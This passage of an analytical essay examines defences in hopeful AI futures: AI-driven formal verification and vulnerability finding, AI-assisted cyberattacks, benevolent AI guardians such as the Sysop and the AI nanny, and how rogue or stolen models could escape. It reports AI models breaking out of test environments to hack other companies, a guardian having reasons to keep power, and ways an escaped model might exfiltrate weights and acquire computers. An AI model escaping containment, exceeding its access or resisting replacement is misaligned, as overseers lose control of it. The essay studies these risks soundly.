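Medical defences need the same scrutiny. Readers of "To Light" need to know how quickly the pill's makers could change it if an attacker designed a virus it didn't stop, and whether people would stay safe in the meantime. Buterin goes further and imagines a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them automatically. That might defeat a new virus within hours, as long as no unauthorised person could send the device instructions.

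## Defence against cyberattack

A device that prints medicines and injects them is only as safe as the software that controls who can give it instructions. The same is true of DNA printers with built-in checks, air testers that download updates, and most of the other defences in hopeful depictions. An author who relies on these defences also needs software that attackers can't break into.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin thinks the cybersecurity "endgame" strongly favours defenders. He notes that many people, including professionals, consider true cybersecurity a lost cause. They think engineers can only repair flaws quickly as they turn up, while governments stockpile flaws they have found to deter attackers.

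### Why software could become safe

A finished program is a fixed list of instructions, so it contains a finite number of flaws. Its developer can normally look for them before anyone else has a copy, and one repair works for every user who installs it. If the developer's AI is as good at finding flaws as any attacker's, the developer can keep finding and repairing them until very few are left. If each search found 90% of the remaining flaws, four rounds of search and repair would reduce 1,000 flaws to an average of 0.1.

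Repeated searches can't find flaws that the tool is unable to recognise. If it misses one kind of flaw that makes up 1% of a thousand, ten will remain however many times the developer runs it. Formal verification avoids this problem for the properties it covers. It means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, and having a computer check every step of the proof. A test tries one input at a time, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs of just 32 bytes. A proof covers all of them, so it can exclude a whole class of flaws, such as reading memory that the program shouldn't access.

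Buterin expects developers to run flaw-finding and verification tools automatically before each release. He also points to better sandboxing, which stops a flaw in one program from affecting the rest of the computer, and to a falling rate of bugs in code written with the best techniques. The bug figures come from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence for a long-term trend. He has since become more specific about the method. Inabinet (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, reports that he expects AI-assisted formal verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity.

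Buterin thinks two kinds of software flaw will remain. Some will exist because human intentions are complicated, so it is hard to describe accurately what a program should do. Others will remain in software where security matters less, because developers will use AI to write far more code instead of making the same amount safer. He argues that neither problem applies to stopping an attacker from taking full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

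He is probably right that people would pay for the highest standard in such machines. But what their owners intend can be complicated too. A hospital wants a ventilator to reject commands from strangers, but may also want it to accept them from an unfamiliar doctor in an emergency. Someone has to decide exactly when that exception applies, and an attacker can try to imitate those conditions.

### What Claude proved

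The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. It took about two person-years to build and about 20 to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A separate program called Rocq checks them, so nobody has to read them all.

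Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Pre-QED*. Anthropic and the company Theorem began with 239 small test programs that developers already used to feed random data to their libraries. They added checks that make a program crash as soon as it misuses memory, and software turned each test program into a theorem stating that it never crashes. Claude then tried to prove the theorem. When it found a real flaw, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. Claude could have cheated by removing the parts of a program that might fail, so the researchers penalised changes and recorded them for auditing. The project found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long.

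Claude proved that each test program finishes normally, without misusing memory or failing its own internal checks, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, and they assume that the mathematical models of the processor and of the Linux operating system match the real ones. The seL4 team proved something much stronger, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the 20 person-years don't directly measure how much labour Claude saved. Still, nobody had applied proofs to so many ordinary libraries before.

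The main weakness is that a test program uses only part of its library. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that the test programs called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. They also invented a small library to show how a correct proof can miss a serious flaw. The library returns a file in pieces, and its test program safely requests one piece and stops. But a program that twice requested 40 bytes from a 64-byte file would also receive 16 bytes of memory from beyond the end of the file, which might contain a password.

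Lim and colleagues then used AI agents to write broader test programs, which make permitted requests in any order and cover an average of 89.3% of the functions. They have published these programs as a challenge for others to prove. The proofs will be harder because they have to allow for any number of requests and for whatever the library stores between them.

Others are extending the method to more common computers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole behaviour of a program on an x86 processor, the type in most laptops and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Progress is fast, but proving how one program behaves is still far from proving how all the software that runs a hospital or a power grid behaves.

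### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in existing software. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting.

Two months later, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners received access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month*. In May, Anthropic reported that people, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real and 62% were both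 real and serious, so the model overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported flaws that didn't exist.

Repairs have been much slower. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects. The maintainers, who look after a project's code and are often volunteers, had repaired 629 of these, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share should rise. Reporting was also behind, because people have to review most findings first, and Anthropic and its reviewers had not yet had time to pass on many of the flaws they had confirmed.

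Anthropic regards the gap between finding flaws and fixing them as a major challenge, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The company is working with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort through reports, and has a programme that lets approved security professionals use its models for legitimate work. AI could also write more of the repairs, but maintainers would still have to check that these didn't break programs that depend on their code.

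### Attacks that AI carried out

Attackers have been using the same abilities. According to SC Media, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers it suspected were sponsored by China had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by Russian-speaking hackers. The Jerusalem Post identifies the target as France in *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Otto (2026) adds in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools gain speed but lose stealth, leaving obvious traces.

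Obvious traces help only if defenders can react in time. In another case, attackers using an AI tool broke into an internet provider, reached its subscriber records and gave themselves lasting access to three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A person might still be reading the first alert by then, so defenders will also need automatic responses.

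Attackers have already used AI against essential services. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that attackers in Mexico used Claude and GPT models to try to get into the Monterrey area's water system, which serves more than five million people. Galois sells formal verification, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that patching is not enough.

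A public list called *AI Hacking Incidents* contains 80 reported attacks from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. Of the 289 since 2023, AI ran 25 by itself and 67 with some human direction, and in the other 197 it assisted a person. The compilers evidently define an automated attack more loosely than Google does. They warn that they can count only what somebody noticed and published, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. None of the reported attacks comes close to devastation in Bostrom's sense.

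### A fix in a day, installed over months

This example uses assumed figures to show how the delay in installing updates works. A million industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, have a flaw in their software. The developer repairs it in a day and publishes an update. Of the million controllers, 5% never get the update. Among the rest, half of those still without it get it in each 30-day period.

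| Time since the update came out | Controllers still exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 978,000 |
| 30 days | 525,000 |
| 60 days | 288,000 |
| 90 days | 169,000 |
| 180 days | 65,000 |
| 1 year | 50,000 |

Publishing the update also alerts attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. This used to take skill and time. According to YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026), Google has found an AI system that turns updates into working attacks without human help. Attackers who needed 60 days to do this would find 288,000 controllers exposed, while those who needed only one day would find 978,000.

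Installing the repair faster would help much more than writing it in an hour instead of a day, which would barely change the table. If every 15 days half of the remaining controllers got the update, about 109,000 would still be exposed after 60 days, and nearly half of those would be controllers that never update.

Operators have good reasons to delay installing updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the operator of a chemical plant would want to test any update before installing it. AI could speed up the testing. Operators could also disconnect old equipment from the internet, or put a small, verified device in front of it that lets through only a few permitted commands. Either measure would give the 50,000 controllers some protection even if they never received an update, though someone would have to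 visit each site.

A steady supply of new flaws makes the problem worse. If one of a machine's many programs gets an important update each month, and half of the machines still missing an update install it each month, only about 29% of machines will have every update at the end of a month. The other 71% will have at least one flaw that attackers can read about. This calculation assumes that machines miss each update independently, whereas a careless operator probably misses several at once. Even so, most machines would stay exposed until developers stopped releasing flawed code, which is why verification before release matters so much.

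### What a perfect program would not protect

A proof is only as good as its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make, now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate a program into formal language and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. They think this was a very good way to find bugs, but it did not establish that the program was correct.

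A specification for encryption software may assume that the encryption method is secure. Someone can then prove that a program carries out the method exactly as its designers described, but the method may still turn out to be breakable. In October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could weaken the cryptography behind private messages and digital money, according to Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. If that happened to a widely used method, programs all over the world would become unsafe even if their code had no mistakes. That would be a serious problem for d/acc, which relies on cryptography.

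Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. A chip might have a design error, or someone at the factory might have added a backdoor. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca reports that the company Harmonic is using its AI agent to verify hardware designs as well as software. But verifying a design does not show that the factory followed it. Buterin wants manufacturers of critical hardware to plan their production around inspection from the start. Replacing hardware would take longer than updating software, which can be downloaded.

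An attacker may not need a technical flaw. A stranger could trick an authorised employee into opening a valve at the wrong moment. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments. Such a payment could go through even if all the software involved worked as its developers intended.

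The personal AI systems that Buterin proposes might catch some of these tricks, and he points to a Taiwanese phone app that already looks for scams and false rumours. Organisations can also require two people to approve a dangerous action. If a trick fooled one person in ten and the two judged independently, it would fool both once in a hundred attempts. But a convincing fake video of their manager might fool them both.

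### Winning in the end and surviving until then

Buterin's argument is mainly about the end state, in which developers find nearly all the important flaws before release. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw-finder would find plenty to exploit. He could therefore be right about the end state even if attackers have the advantage first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

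For a novel set in 2070 to be believable, software must be secure by then, at least in the machines that keep people alive. People must also have survived the intervening years, but those years could include blackouts, thefts and a few terrible months. A policy for the present has to meet a higher standard, because the people who adopt it will live through the transition. Altman's proposal to make superintelligence cheap and widely available is such a policy, so showing that software will eventually be safe would not be enough to defend it.

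The evidence from 2026 supports the optimistic view of the end state. Claude's proofs show that AI can exclude whole classes of flaws from compiled code, and there is no obvious reason why better models couldn't do the same for the other functions of each library, and then for larger systems. For anything as complicated as a power grid, the optimistic view is still a forecast.

The evidence about the transition is much less encouraging. Maintainers have fixed about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and attackers are succeeding against essential services. Early access to new models helps defenders, but the best downloadable models catch up within about half a year, when many machines will still not have been updated.

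Engineers can often restore a computer from a backup after a cyberattack, which gives defenders an advantage they lack in a pandemic. A bad transition would probably be costly and frightening without devastating civilisation. The exceptions are systems where one break-in could do irreversible harm, such as nuclear command, machines that make DNA, and the computers that store the weights of a dangerous AI. "Core Central" adds another, because an intruder who took over its central AI could harm nearly every society at once. An author could have engineers verify these systems first and keep them off the internet until that is done.

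The end state might not last, either. Developers add features, manufacturers change their chips, and each change can introduce flaws or make an old proof irrelevant. A society whose AI systems rewrote most of its software every year would have to verify it again each time, and could spend much of its time in transition. It would be safer to let entertainment and shopping software change as fast as people liked, but keep the programs that run water plants small, old-fashioned and thoroughly verified.

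## Worlds policed by benevolent AI guardians

Filters, vaccines and verified software protect people only if someone prepares them in time, and mostly against dangers people have foreseen. In some depictions, an AI guardian stronger than any potential challenger provides all the protection instead. It acts against certain dangers and otherwise leaves people free, so a society could in principle keep private homes and home laboratories even after someone discovered an easy way to kill millions.

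How safe and free such a world would be depends on what the guardian forbids, how it learns of violations, what force it uses and who can change its rules.

### An operating system for the solar system

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was much more hopeful about superintelligence than he later became. He describes a "Sysop Scenario" in which a benevolent superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they pleased with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. He admits that the scenario sounds like a child's fantasy, and uses it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

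Yudkowsky draws part of his case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of its characters are minds running on computers, in communities called polises, and everyone is free, immortal and rich. He complains that Egan never explains why they have also become peaceful, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

Suppose attack is easier than defence, and each new superintelligence founds its own community. Most of these communities are good, and the few bad ones keep to themselves, until one sets out to conquer the rest. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 64% after 52 of them and 98% after 200. A Sysop would prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence.

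If defence is easier than attack, he sees a worse problem, the "hell polis". Rulers behind impregnable defences could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could stop them. This is a serious objection to any world that relies on strong defences, because they protect tyrannies as well as free communities. The Sysop would prevent this by running underneath every community and refusing to carry out the torture.

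To do this, it would have to know what was happening everywhere. Yudkowsky expects it to keep watch even on an Earth set aside for people who had rejected advanced technology, so that nobody there could build a conscious AI at home and torment it. It would watch people more completely than Bostrom's freedom tags would, though no human officer would need to see the results.

The Sysop is also a draw from the deck, so at the same odds there would be a 2% chance that the superintelligence in charge of everything was itself the aggressor. One draw is far safer than 200, but nobody could resist a Sysop that went wrong. Yudkowsky leaves the decision about whether to have a Sysop to the AI, not its programmers. If the AI found that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, or that people who hate Sysops would suffer more than the victims of hell polises, it would have to support many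 independent civilisations instead.

### A nanny with a deadline

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a weaker, temporary guardian. This "AI nanny" would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the world through online and physical surveillance systems and act through a huge number of robots, along with self-driving cars, factories and automatic building systems.

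The guardian's makers would give it goals that it was strongly inclined never to change. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and would avoid making itself much more intelligent quickly. It would also avoid any act that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

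Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. He imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He dislikes bosses and calls himself a rebel, but he accepts the idea of an AI nanny, as he accepts government, because people would probably be worse off without it. Installing one would take either unusual cooperation between the great powers or a single group that acted without asking anyone.

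He chose 200 years for convenience and says he has no idea what would happen afterwards. People would use the time to work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a nanny that would prevent superintelligence permanently.

### Guardians that people hardly notice

A guardian powerful enough to stop every rival would make the world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton.

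Bostrom thinks that if the singleton were a superintelligent machine, people might almost never notice it in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else to people. He warns against assuming that it would be rigid and meddlesome like a large human bureaucracy. It would protect against threats from states as well as lone attackers, since no country could gain by starting an arms race that the singleton would not let it win.

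*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two guardians from Tegmark's *Life 3.0* that stay in the background. One, the "Protector God", is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful. It tries to make people as happy as possible, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It could secretly stop a biological attack by killing the attacker's virus cultures. But people would guess that it existed if it stopped a missile in mid-air or ended an epidemic overnight, so it would sometimes have to choose between staying hidden and saving lives. People also couldn't vote to change its rules without knowing that it had any.

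The "Gatekeeper" has one task, to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, and it interferes as little as it can. This is the narrowest mandate in any of these worlds, and it leaves most of the dangers in place. Nothing in the description suggests that the Gatekeeper would stop a person from releasing an engineered virus or two countries from fighting a nuclear war. People would still need the filters, vaccines and treaties found in other depictions. The arrangement also has a serious drawback, which is that technological progress would stay limited forever.

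The "Benevolent Dictator", with its security bracelets and its ban on every kind of harm, is at the other extreme.

### The Culture and Prime Intellect

In Banks's Culture novels, immensely intelligent Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where most people live. The Culture has hardly any laws. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a citizen tells a foreigner that a robot called a slap-drone follows a murderer around to prevent a second murder, and that people stop inviting the murderer to parties.

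This arrangement is humane, but it begins only after somebody has died, so it would not stop someone whose first crime was to start a pandemic. The Culture is safe from such people mainly because the Minds run almost everything and can notice a plot early. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a bereaved soldier comes to a Culture world to destroy the Mind that runs it, which would kill billions. He wants revenge for a civil war that the Culture's interference caused in his civilisation, and he does not care whether he survives, but the Mind discovers the plan in time.

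Citizens of the Culture can vote on important questions, and they can leave. When the Culture goes to war with the Idiran empire, a large group breaks away in protest. But the Minds know far more than the voters do. In *Excession* (1996), several Minds conspire to provoke a war with the Affront, a cruel species they think the Culture should have subdued long ago. Other Minds become suspicious, but too late to prevent the war.

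Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002) shows a guardian going wrong while doing what its rules require. Prime Intellect is a computer that must not let a human come to harm, a rule based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. When it discovers how to control matter directly, it abolishes disease and ageing, then remakes the universe so that nobody can die. People can have anything they want except real risk. The main character, Caroline, was very old and close to death when Prime Intellect restored her. She becomes famous for having herself killed in elaborate ways, and it brings her back each time.

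No pathogen or stolen weapon could threaten anyone in this world, but the guardian's rule makes no exception for harm that people choose. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both wanted their guardians to end only *involuntary* death, which would have allowed Caroline to die. But their guardians would have to judge whether a choice is really voluntary, and reasonable people would disagree about cases such as a depressed teenager who asks to die or a cult that asks for permission to poison its own members.

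### The handover in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* ends with a guardian in a more limited role. Astral Codex Ten explains that government would have two layers. Human leaders would keep the "policy layer" of everyday decisions. Around 2040, AI systems would take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. If somebody attempted a coup and ordered a launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

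The reasoning is that once AI systems are trustworthy, the remaining dangers come mostly from people. A government could cheat on the treaty or abandon it, and countries could still go to war. An AI with the final say over the most dangerous powers could prevent the worst of this without running schools or setting taxes.

Until the handover, safety depends mainly on confinement. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying out the AIs' weights would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. Once the AIs are in charge, safety depends on their good intentions. The AI Futures Project hopes that by then AIs will have solved alignment, after doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In the best case, researchers would replace present AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that it was aligned, though the proof would again show only that the AI met its specification,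 which could be flawed.

The systems that first receive control of the weapons are only about as capable as the best human experts. Building a superintelligence is a separate step that requires a higher standard of proof. It comes soon afterwards in the scenario, but Astral Codex Ten says the quick timing is for the sake of the story, and that people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

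The authors are less sure of this part than of their chip controls. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls it by far the most speculative part of the scenario and notes that they keep it in an epilogue. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one author agreed that it might be very difficult to make AI systems philosophically competent enough to solve the problems people would leave to them, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

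Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to police, since governments already keep them under central control and an AI could block a launch by withholding a code. Pathogens have no launch code, so to stop someone from growing one in a kitchen, the AI would need cameras, inspectors or robots, and the sovereignty layer would start to extend into everyday life. An author who wants to keep the two layers separate still has to explain who would handle biological threats.

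### Knowing that the guardian is safe

All these worlds depend on someone having solved alignment to an unusually high standard. The standard has to be high because nobody could withdraw, as a company can withdraw a chatbot, a misbehaving guardian that was stronger than everyone else. Nobody could test it realistically beforehand either, because it would not have that much power until people put it in charge.

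Goertzel thinks a nanny would be easier to build than a superintelligence that keeps its good intentions while repeatedly rewriting itself, because the nanny is designed to change slowly. According to the reference page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Limiting self-modification probably does remove one difficulty, but someone must still describe the nanny's goals correctly. Goertzel concedes that the nanny might misinterpret those goals, including the goal of listening to people who say it has made such a mistake.

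Goertzel and Yudkowsky argue that a guardian would not become corrupt as human rulers do, because people evolved to abuse power when doing so left them more descendants, whereas an AI has only the motives its makers give it. This is a good argument that a machine would not become greedy, but a weaker one that it would give up power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying in control. Goertzel dismisses this worry as applying mainly to AIs competing with equals. Yet the nanny's mandate to suppress technologies that threaten its work gives it a reason to hold on to power even without rivals.

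Present AI systems are far from trustworthy enough to serve as guardians. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an incident in which a model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and hack another company in search of the answers to its test. Astral Codex Ten considers today's systems only slightly misaligned, but warns that they may become less aligned as they grow more capable, partly because they will have more options unlike anything in their training. A guardian's most important decisions, such as how to respond to the first attempted coup, would probably involve such options. A trustworthy guardian could still exist in 2040, but an author who imagines one in 2030 needs to explain how these problems were solved so quickly.

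Goertzel's best reply is that an AI guardian only has to be safer than the alternatives. Suppose that a good guardian would prevent nine out of ten catastrophes, and a bad one would itself be a catastrophe. If the world without a guardian faced a 20% risk over some period, building one would reduce the total risk as long as its chance of being bad was below about 18%. If the world faced only a 2% risk, that chance would have to be below 1.8%. People should probably demand better odds than these, because survivors could rebuild after a terrible pandemic but might never be able to under a bad guardian.

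### Several guardians

The last point is also Bostrom's main worry about singletons. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. If a singleton went bad, there would be no rivals to overtake it and no other society for its people to move to or compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders, which could help people discover better ways to live. But a singleton that had gone bad would have no reason to preserve that variety.

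A more direct remedy is to have several guardians check one another. In *AI 2040*, different countries or companies would probably give their AIs their own values, and the AIs would settle their conflicts by bargaining. Suppose there are three guardians, each of which misses 1% of real attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless acts for attacks. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many have to agree before any of them uses force:

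| Rule | Attacks missed out of 8,000 | Harmless acts stopped per million judged |
|---|---|---|
| A single guardian decides | 80 | 10,000 |
| Any one of three may act | 0.008 | 29,701 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.4 | 298 |
| All three must agree | 238 | 1 |

Letting any one guardian act alone would give a better than 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 potential attackers, but it would also lead to nearly 30,000 wrongful interventions per million harmless acts. Requiring all three to agree would almost never lead to a wrongful intervention, but it would let hundreds of attacks through. Requiring two of the three to agree is a reasonable compromise for most crimes, but not for a pathogen that could cause a catastrophe if released once.

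Companies that trained their guardians by similar methods would also give them similar blind spots. If all three guardians missed the same one attack in a thousand, at least eight of the 8,000 would succeed under any rule. The guardians might also collude. Astral Codex Ten expects people to find the bargaining between AIs incomprehensible, so people could not easily tell a fair compromise from a conspiracy like the one in *Excession*.

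Independent guardians pose a different danger when they serve different countries. People would be much safer if American and Chinese AIs both refused to launch nuclear weapons first. But if only the American AIs refused, and they also refused to retaliate, China could threaten the United States without fear of a nuclear response. The countries would need to check each other's guardians as carefully as they had checked each other's chips.

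### Danger and dissent

A guardian that prevents mass murder has to decide what counts as preparing for it, and some of its mandates could also apply to its critics. Goertzel's nanny may suppress any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals. That would include a bomb aimed at its computers, but it could also include private messages it could not read, or an AI that a dissatisfied country built to replace it. People are supposed to spend the 200 years designing a better AI, so the nanny would have to distinguish that research from attempts to overthrow it.

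The nanny's reluctance to do what a strong majority would oppose offers some protection against this, but it protects popular causes best. If 80% of people wanted the authorities to break up a harmless sect, that reluctance would not protect the sect's members.

The nuclear veto in *AI 2040* has a similar problem. The AI can easily refuse orders from coup leaders when everybody knows who the lawful president is. But after a disputed election, two people might claim the office, each backed by some courts and generals. The AI would have to decide whose orders to follow, and that choice might decide who governed the country. It could refuse orders from both until people settled the dispute, but a foreign enemy might take advantage of the delay.

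A narrow mandate would avoid many of these conflicts. A guardian that acted only against contagious weapons, nuclear launches and rival superintelligences would have little reason to interfere with a newspaper or a political party. But it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to list, such as the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb. A general rule, such as preventing any act likely to kill a million people, would cover unknown dangers, but it might also cover a revolution, a strike at the power stations or a campaign against vaccination. An author who gives the guardian such a rule has to trust its judgement about politics.

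### Changing the rules later

Any list of dangers reflects the values of the people who wrote it. If slave owners had built a guardian in 1800, they would have told it to prevent slave revolts, and it might still be doing so. Bostrom notes that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be stable forever. An author who gives a guardian the values of 2045 assumes that the people of 2045 have no comparable blind spot.

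Yudkowsky proposes a guardian that can improve its own morality. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. For example, if its programmers had approved of slavery, it could still have come to oppose the practice. But people could no longer restrict it to a fixed list of dangers, and they might not be able to tell whether it had corrected its programmers' morals or escaped their control.

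Values could become fixed even if the guardian left people completely free. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post predicted that religious believers would ask their personal AIs to keep them faithful, and that others would imitate them to prove their loyalty. Another participant thought few people would choose to stop changing altogether, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who did not understand what they were giving up. Enforcing that rule would give the guardian power over which beliefs people could commit to for life.

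Goertzel's 200-year limit would prevent one set of values from ruling forever, provided that the nanny obeyed it. If people had not found a trustworthy successor by then, the nanny could hand the world to an AI that nobody trusted, or break its promise and rule for another century, which would make the limit almost meaningless. By that time nobody alive would remember how to manage catastrophic risks without it. Shorter terms, each renewable only by vote, would at least give people practice in making the decision, but they would need some other protection in place before they could safely vote no.

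Letting people amend the rules at any time seems better, but that right would last only as long as the guardian chose to respect it. A safeguard Yudkowsky proposed for AIs that are still developing has the same limit. After making 50,000 unsupervised improvements to itself, the AI would stop and call its programmers. If it continued to 51,000, it would suspend itself, and shortly after that a separate program would shut it down. He acknowledged that the separate program would work only on an AI too immature to notice it. A more mature AI would have to agree with the reasons for stopping.

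People could also abuse that right. If a simple majority could change the rules, it could turn the most powerful police force in history against everyone else. If an amendment needed 90% of the vote, just over 10% of voters could keep a cruel or outdated rule in force. *AI 2040* leaves ordinary policy to people, but somebody has to decide whether a new issue counts as ordinary policy. For example, a law cutting off electricity to the guardian's data centres would be both an energy policy and a challenge to the guardian's power.

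Rodriguez and Cox say that Plan A keeps "the whole thing reversible" during its cautious decade. For most of that time, each country can destroy the other's data centres if something goes wrong. This threat would be much weaker once AI systems controlled the weapons, and it would probably be empty against a superintelligence. The scenario's main method of reversing a mistake therefore no longer works well by the time of the handover, the step that most needs to be reversible.

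The original rules might also favour the people who install the guardian. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a commenter argued that for every plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a nearly identical one that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that the companies and governments in charge would always do better by choosing the second. The public could refuse the second plan if it understood the difference, but the commenter was very pessimistic that voters would manage this. With a guardian, the difference might be a few lines of instructions specifying whose orders it may never refuse. Citizens would need to be able to read those lines and confirm that the guardian was following them before it took control.

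## Stopping rogue and stolen AI systems

A single all-powerful guardian could shut down a rogue AI as soon as one appeared. Most other depicted worlds have many governments, companies and AI systems, none of which has that much power. A writer who depicts such a world has to explain what happens when a dangerous AI gets loose.

Suppose that in 2035 a company trains a model that can break into computer systems, earn money and carry out plans lasting months. The company runs it only on its own computers. The model could escape, a thief could copy it, or someone could release it on purpose. It would then need computers, money and time, and defenders would have to notice it, locate it and remove it.

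### How it gets out

As long as the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can try to switch it off. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. To escape completely, a model would have to copy its weights to computers its developer didn't control and start running there.

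A thief also has to copy the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing its staff and exploiting flaws in its software. It also described five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching the highest level would take much more investment. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues were still urging governments to strengthen protection of weights and training techniques. By 2026, developers also had to worry about attacks from the models they were testing. OpenAI found that its models had attacked its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

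Model weights are large files, which gives defenders one advantage. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second can copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours, but at ten kilobits a second it would take about 25 years. The guarded data centres in *AI 2040* rely on this kind of limit. But a connection that slow could carry text to only a few dozen readers at a time, so it would suit isolated research better than a service with millions of customers.

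An employee who believes that everyone should have the model could publish its weights, or the company could. Nobody could then recall the model, because each download is a complete copy that works without any contact with the developer. The developer could add a program that blocks the model from running without permission, but users could run the weights with different software. If 10,000 people downloaded the model and 99.9% of them deleted it, ten would still have it, and any of them could share it again.

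### Computers, money and time

A model's weights do nothing until someone, or the model itself, runs them on suitable chips. Export controls or other limits on chips would make them harder to get, but a thief working for a government might already have a data centre. Other countries would then have to negotiate, threaten sabotage or protect themselves against whatever the thief used the model for, because they could not simply send in technicians to delete it.

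An escaped model would have to find computers to run on. It could break into them, or rent them with money it had stolen or earned by working online under a false name. In *AI 2040*, one per cent of the world's chips at the start of 2029 would be equivalent to about two million H100s, worth about $80 billion. Nobody could steal that many at once without being noticed, so a rogue model would probably have to start with far fewer.

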